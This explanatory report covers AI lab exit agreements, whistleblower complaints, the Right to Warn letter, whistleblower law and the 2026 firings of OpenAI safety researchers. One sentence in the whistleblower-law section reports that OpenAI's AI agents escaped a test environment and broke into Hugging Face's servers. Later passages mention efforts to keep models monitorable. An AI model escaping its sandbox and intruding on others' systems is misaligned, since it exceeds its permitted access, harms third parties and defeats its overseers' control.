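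*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* borrowed an idea from internet companies, some of which used to state on their websites that they had never received a secret order for customer data. They deleted the statement when such an order came, so readers could infer that they had received one. Former OpenAI employees could similarly announce that they were free to criticise the company, which would make the silence of others stronger evidence that they were not. The post estimated that the agreements had silenced hundreds of people, few of whom had publicly confirmed their release.

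OpenAI was vaguer about tender offers. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. Piper wanted a firm commitment that OpenAI would not exclude anyone for refusing to sign or for criticising the company.

OpenAI gave up the promise not to criticise, but it did not publicly release former staff from their ordinary duty to keep internal information confidential. A former researcher could now say that a safety test had been rushed, but might still be unable to publish the results that would prove it. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency, but that would not help someone who wanted to inform the public.

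### The complaint to the SEC and the questions from Congress

In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained about the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American investment law. According to Warren and Trahan's U.S. Senate letter, the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. They also alleged that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, had to keep the agreements secret and had to waive the rewards Congress offers whistleblowers.

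In July the whistleblowers urged the commissioners to "immediately approve an investigation", according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). They argued that OpenAI's reforms should not end the matter. The SEC had sanctioned the contractor KBR in 2015 over similar wording, even though KBR had agreed to fix it.

Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said that the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). No outcome appears to be public. The SEC still enforces the rule against impeding people from reporting possible violations to its staff. In May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from making such reports, as Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement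 Developments for May 2026* (2026) describes.

Members of Congress asked OpenAI for evidence that its practices had changed. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wanted copies of the revised agreements, the number of SEC investigations into the company, and a record of every time an employee had asked permission to give information to federal authorities. A week later, on 8 August, Warren and Trahan asked about the "Integrity Line", an anonymous channel for concerns that OpenAI said it had opened in March. They wanted to know how many reports it had received, how many had reached the board, and whether anyone had suffered for using it. They also asked whether the employee handbook, which now prohibited retaliation, would override a conflicting contract.

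A company does not have to answer letters like these. In public, OpenAI has mainly offered its own assurance that it voided the clauses and updated its documents. Figures from the Integrity Line would be more useful, because they would show whether staff trusted the line enough to use it.

### Anthropic's agreements, and what labs ask for now

In the summer of 2024 a forum participant, citing private information, alleged that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. He said it had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had been removing them since 1 June because their routine use "conflicts with our mission". He added that people who had signed were free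 to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against anyone raising safety concerns.

McCandlish also said that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could reveal them. Nanda, a former Anthropic employee, contradicted him in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, writing that he had signed a secret non-disparagement agreement when he left in mid-2022 after six months. He added in the discussion that the agreement had explicitly forbidden him to mention it. McCandlish then clarified that he was not claiming that Anthropic had never offered confidential agreements. Anthropic released Nanda from the whole agreement at his request.

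Nanda had received cash for signing and had no equity to lose. He did not think Anthropic had acted very badly, though he wrote that "in hindsight I undervalued my ability to speak freely". The pressure on him was much milder than at OpenAI, because he could have refused and been no worse off. Another participant said that an investor and a law firm had given their own startup standard severance letters containing both kinds of clause. Critics replied that Anthropic should have checked its paperwork sooner and disclosed the practice when the OpenAI story broke. A secret agreement misleads outsiders about what former staff think just as much when it is signed for cash as when it is signed to protect equity.

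It is much less clear what AI labs ask departing staff to sign in 2026. Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September and immediately criticised the industry. He told Mills that he had left after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He therefore lost it under an ordinary vesting schedule, so his case is not evidence of what Anthropic's current exit agreements require. Coxon said "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but people who leave with vested equity still stand to gain from a higher valuation.

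### How the silence affects those who remain

In a hypothetical case, 30 people leave a company because they think it is dangerous, and an exit agreement silences 27 of them. An observer who doesn't know about the agreement, and assumes that four in five critics would speak up, hears three and infers that there were about four. An observer who knows that nine in ten are silenced infers the correct number, 30. Hiding the agreement therefore does further harm, because people who know about it can correct for the missing criticism.

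OpenAI's current employees could make this mistake too. They would normally see the exit papers only when they left, and Vox's sources said the news caused a "firestorm" inside the company, which suggests that many had not known about the provision. It was already four years old in November 2023, when employees were deciding whether to sign the letter for Altman's return. Some former colleagues with reasons to distrust him may have been unable to share those reasons with them.

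Former employees who stay silent are not showing groupthink in Janis's sense, because they no longer belong to the group and have no need to preserve its harmony. They can have clear views and keep quiet because speaking might cost them their equity. If the company releases them from their agreements, they can speak without changing their minds. Some former staff did speak after May 2024, in the Right to Warn letter that June and in the 2025 court brief, although Kokotajlo and Leike had already spoken out without waiting for a release.

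The exit agreements could have fed groupthink among the employees who stayed. In Janis's account of groupthink, members of a group take silence for agreement. An employee with doubts who sees colleagues leave without complaint may decide that the doubts are unreasonable and stop raising them. The agreements would then have helped create a real consensus among people who had not signed them. Nobody has shown that this happened at OpenAI, where staff could also hear from departing friends in private or before those friends signed. Researchers could help test the idea by asking employees how they had interpreted earlier departures and whether the news about the agreements in May 2024 changed their minds.

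## The Right to Warn letter, and what has happened to those who spoke

On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after Vox revealed OpenAI's exit agreements, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). The letter went well beyond the exit agreements, asking the labs to let staff take concerns about risk outside the company and, as a last resort, publish confidential information. OpenAI has since fired several people who had raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups, but denies that this was the reason. Other employees have openly criticised their companies over the same period, and some have kept their jobs and got results.

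### Thirteen signatories and four principles

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda was working there after an earlier job at Anthropic. The other six, four current and two former OpenAI employees, signed anonymously, so nobody then working at OpenAI gave their name. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

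The signatories argued that AI companies know much that outsiders don't, including how capable their systems are and how well the safeguards work. The companies had only weak obligations to share this with governments and none to share it with the public, and they had financial reasons to avoid oversight. That left employees among the few people who could hold a company to account, but confidentiality agreements let them complain only to the company itself, which might be at fault. Ordinary whistleblower law gave them little help because it focuses on illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

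They asked the companies to accept four principles:

1. A company would not make or enforce any agreement that stops people criticising it over risk, and would not touch the vested equity of someone who did. OpenAI's exit agreements were the obvious target.
2. A company would help set up a channel through which current and former staff could reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Staff would be able to verify that the channel kept them anonymous.
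3. A company would support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns with those same recipients or with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. A company would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risk after other processes had failed.

Under the fourth principle, staff would be free to go straight to the public only until an adequate anonymous channel exists, after which they should use that channel first. The signatories did not define "adequate" or say who would decide that a process had failed.

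### The objections, and OpenAI's response

Some readers found the letter short on specifics. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint to the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Platformer also objected that people who sign such letters rarely connect their fears to particular products or decisions.

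Platformer suggested that the signatories' agreements forbade them to say more. This is plausible but hard to test from outside, because people might write the same vague letter whether or not they had damning evidence. Nanda gave another explanation. He said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers, and had signed because any lab trying to build AGI should have to earn the public's trust. He, at least, was asking for a procedure rather than hinting at hidden wrongdoing.

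Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to the fourth principle, arguing that it would give safety staff "carte blanche" to publish secrets on their own judgement, even though some of those secrets could be dangerous in themselves (reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #8*, 2024). He wanted some kind of whistleblower protection, but thought it would have been enough to protect discussion of risk that left out confidential material. He said lab leaders had for years informally let staff talk publicly about catastrophe on the single condition that they kept company secrets. If safety staff claimed a right to break that condition, he expected product teams to stop inviting them to sensitive meetings.

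Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed about the meetings. She wrote that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions, knowing she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. But she was describing concerns raised inside a company, while Achiam was worried about people who take them outside. Hilton addressed that worry more directly, arguing that labs make voluntary promises about safety testing, and a team under commercial pressure may get too little time to keep them. An employee who noticed would have nobody to tell except the company that had broken its promise.

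Saunders and Ziegler said the letter's aim was to create a procedure that people would actually use. Mowshowitz thought companies were unlikely to create one unless they faced some consequence for not doing so, but he also thought the fourth principle went too far as written. He would have kept the first three and left people to break confidentiality only in extreme cases, knowing they might lose their jobs, though he thought it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blackball them. Achiam and the signatories disagree less than they seem to, since both accept that some protection has to exist. They differ over what an employee may do when the company's channel fails, and a regulator able to receive secrets in confidence would remove much of that disagreement.

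OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, told the New York Times that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed "that rigorous debate is crucial". In that statement, she neither accepted nor rejected any of the four principles. By then OpenAI had opened its anonymous hotline and promised to drop most non-disparagement clauses, which partly met the first two principles. Google declined to comment.

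### What whistleblower law covers

The United States has no single whistleblower law. Federal employees are protected when they report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a rule, but protection for private employees is generally tied to particular kinds of wrongdoing. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates the gap with an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body.

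California's SB 53, an AI-specific law, has been in force since January 2026. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it protects safety disclosures only where the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. It might not cover a researcher's warning that a model could help someone poison a dozen people.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to private AI employees. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, includes its own version of these protections. All three were still proposals in August 2026. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, consider Grassley's act the best of them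 but still see significant gaps in it.

Legal protection also depends on whom an employee tells. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, who wrote that California protects people who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their own company, but not those who go to "private third parties or the press". Bullock knew of no law that covers disclosures to outside AI safety organisations, and thought that probably none should. The Right to Warn signatories wanted such an organisation among the permitted recipients, arguing that independent experts may understand a technical risk better than a government office does. But a company has less assurance that a private group will keep its secrets.

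### Dismissals with two explanations

Even an employee covered by the law has to show that the employer acted against them because of the warning. OpenAI has given another reason in each disputed case.

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, in April 2024, reportedly for leaking. According to Mowshowitz's summary of a later podcast appearance, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI was poorly protected against espionage, particularly by China. He said he sent it to the board after a major security incident, and HR gave him an official warning for doing so. He also said that when OpenAI fired him, he learned the memo was why he was dismissed rather than warned again.

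The supposed leak was a brainstorming document that Aschenbrenner had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. He said he had first removed the confidential parts, and that OpenAI could point only to a line about planning for AGI in 2027–28, which was already public. OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming when he could not remember who had received the document. He lost close to $1 million in equity that was about to vest, and turned down an offer to keep it if he signed the exit documents.

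Aschenbrenner was also one of the few employees who had not signed the 2023 staff letter. He agreed that the board should resign but objected that the letter did not call for an independent replacement. He also said there had been pressure to sign, which others had described only anonymously. According to him, before OpenAI fired him, it asked about his team's loyalty and what he had done during the board crisis. If so, the company still cared months later which side employees had taken. Mowshowitz had seen no denial from OpenAI more than a week after the podcast, but that proves little because companies often don't comment on dismissals.

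In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing invites suspicion, but a safety executive presumably raises objections often, so almost any dismissal would come soon after one.

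The dispute in autumn 2026 is better documented. On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to examine the incident independently.

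OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust their work depended on. It told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, but did not disclose them (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

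The researchers replied on 8 October in an open letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave a separate account of each case:

- Korbak had dealt with METR as part of his job, and said he had tried to follow company policies that were still taking shape during the investigation. He wrote elsewhere that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR.
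- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, meaning that people can still check a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The letter says that he discussed this with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and took sensitive details out of documents before sharing them.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

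They also denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about whether OpenAI could monitor its new Astra model. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors lasting access, to avoid making its models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how staff may work with external groups.

Wang's case does not fit the simplest version of either story, because opening an executive's email is not a disclosure to a safety group, and an accident reported within minutes would be a surprising reason to fire somebody. The dispute over Korbak and Balesni is about what the rules were. In their letter, they appeal mostly to the "norms" of the time and concede that OpenAI was still developing the relevant policies. Staff could have believed in good faith that they were allowed to share something the company regarded as secret.

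Congressman Greg Casar said it looked as though OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. Bullock withheld judgement because he did not know what the three had shared or with whom, but added that a firing could be legal and still be wrong. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The two sides still disagreed on 23 October, when EconoTimes published *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The company's investigation does not appear to be public.

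It would be especially useful to know whether colleagues who shared similar material in similar ways kept their jobs. In 2024 Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who founded METR, listed stricter enforcement of confidentiality rules among the informal ways a lab can punish a critic. Proof that an employee broke a rule would therefore not settle Aschenbrenner's case or those of October 2026, because the employer could still be retaliating by enforcing the rule selectively.

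The three researchers said the firings had left former colleagues afraid to speak. They are not neutral witnesses, but they also wrote that, until the week OpenAI fired them, staff could disagree openly and were encouraged by managers to consult outside experts. Given their grievance against the company, they had little reason to exaggerate how open it used to be.

### Staff who objected in public

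Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is also evidence against the idea that labs have silenced their staff. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Coxon attacked the company's safety practices as he left, and that several colleagues who still worked there publicly endorsed his concerns. Their endorsements are more telling than his criticism because they still had jobs at Anthropic to lose. How Anthropic treats them over the next year will show more about its tolerance for dissent than the endorsements do.

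The resignation also largely motivated a bipartisan AI safety bill that three senators were working on, according to unnamed people interviewed by Semafor and cited by LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the "pacing the frontier" petition in 2026. Korbak and colleagues count 394 from OpenAI, far fewer than the 745 who signed the staff letter in 2023, although the company has grown a great deal since. The smaller number may be a better guide to what people think, because there is less pressure to sign when most colleagues have not. Wang had coined the term "pacing", but the researchers' letter does not link her dismissal to the petition.

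OpenAI's staff also opposed the politics of its president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. The group campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation. Some OpenAI researchers openly criticised it, and Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that employees' own political donations aligned with those of Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor.

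Brockman then told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million. He called the matter "so much of a distraction", Stan (2026) reported on 1 October in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Lovely (2026) drew on internal messages in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* and credited the employees for his decision.

They were probably not the only cause. The super PAC had drawn intense criticism outside the company, and Curi's sources said executives were adapting to a public backlash against AI in any case. The reversal may not have lasted. Later in October, the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 published *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*. According to its headline, Brockman gave $25 million to the anti-regulation side. It is unclear whether this was new money or the first half of the original promise.

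Employees told Curi that they had also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said that the speed of the company's technological progress ultimately drives its policy.

### Who can afford to object

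Curi attributes the researchers' influence to their scarcity. Labs need highly specialised people to keep improving their models, but there are very few of them, and in 2025 competition pushed pay for the most sought-after into the hundreds of millions of dollars. A researcher who leaves may be impossible to replace and may join a rival. Such researchers can easily find another job and may already be rich enough not to need one. One OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives now have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top researchers. Many labs also began as research groups that prized openness, and they still let staff argue freely on social media.

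This leverage has limits even for well-known people. Korbak and Balesni had helped start an influential cross-industry paper on monitoring AI, and OpenAI fired them anyway. Perhaps a lab will tolerate public criticism from valued staff but not a suspected breach of confidentiality, which is roughly the bargain Achiam described. Or perhaps it fears losing the people who make its models more capable much more than those who study the dangers. Three dismissals are too few to show which explanation is right.

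Programme managers, junior testers and contractors probably have much less protection. They are easier to replace, they have less money to fall back on, and newspapers are less likely to notice if they leave. No public survey compares how freely they and star researchers speak. The open dissent of 2026 is weak evidence on this question, because the people with the most leverage are the most likely to be heard. An anonymous channel and legal protection matter most to people without that leverage. The four serving OpenAI employees who withheld their names in June 2024 presumably thought signing openly was too risky.
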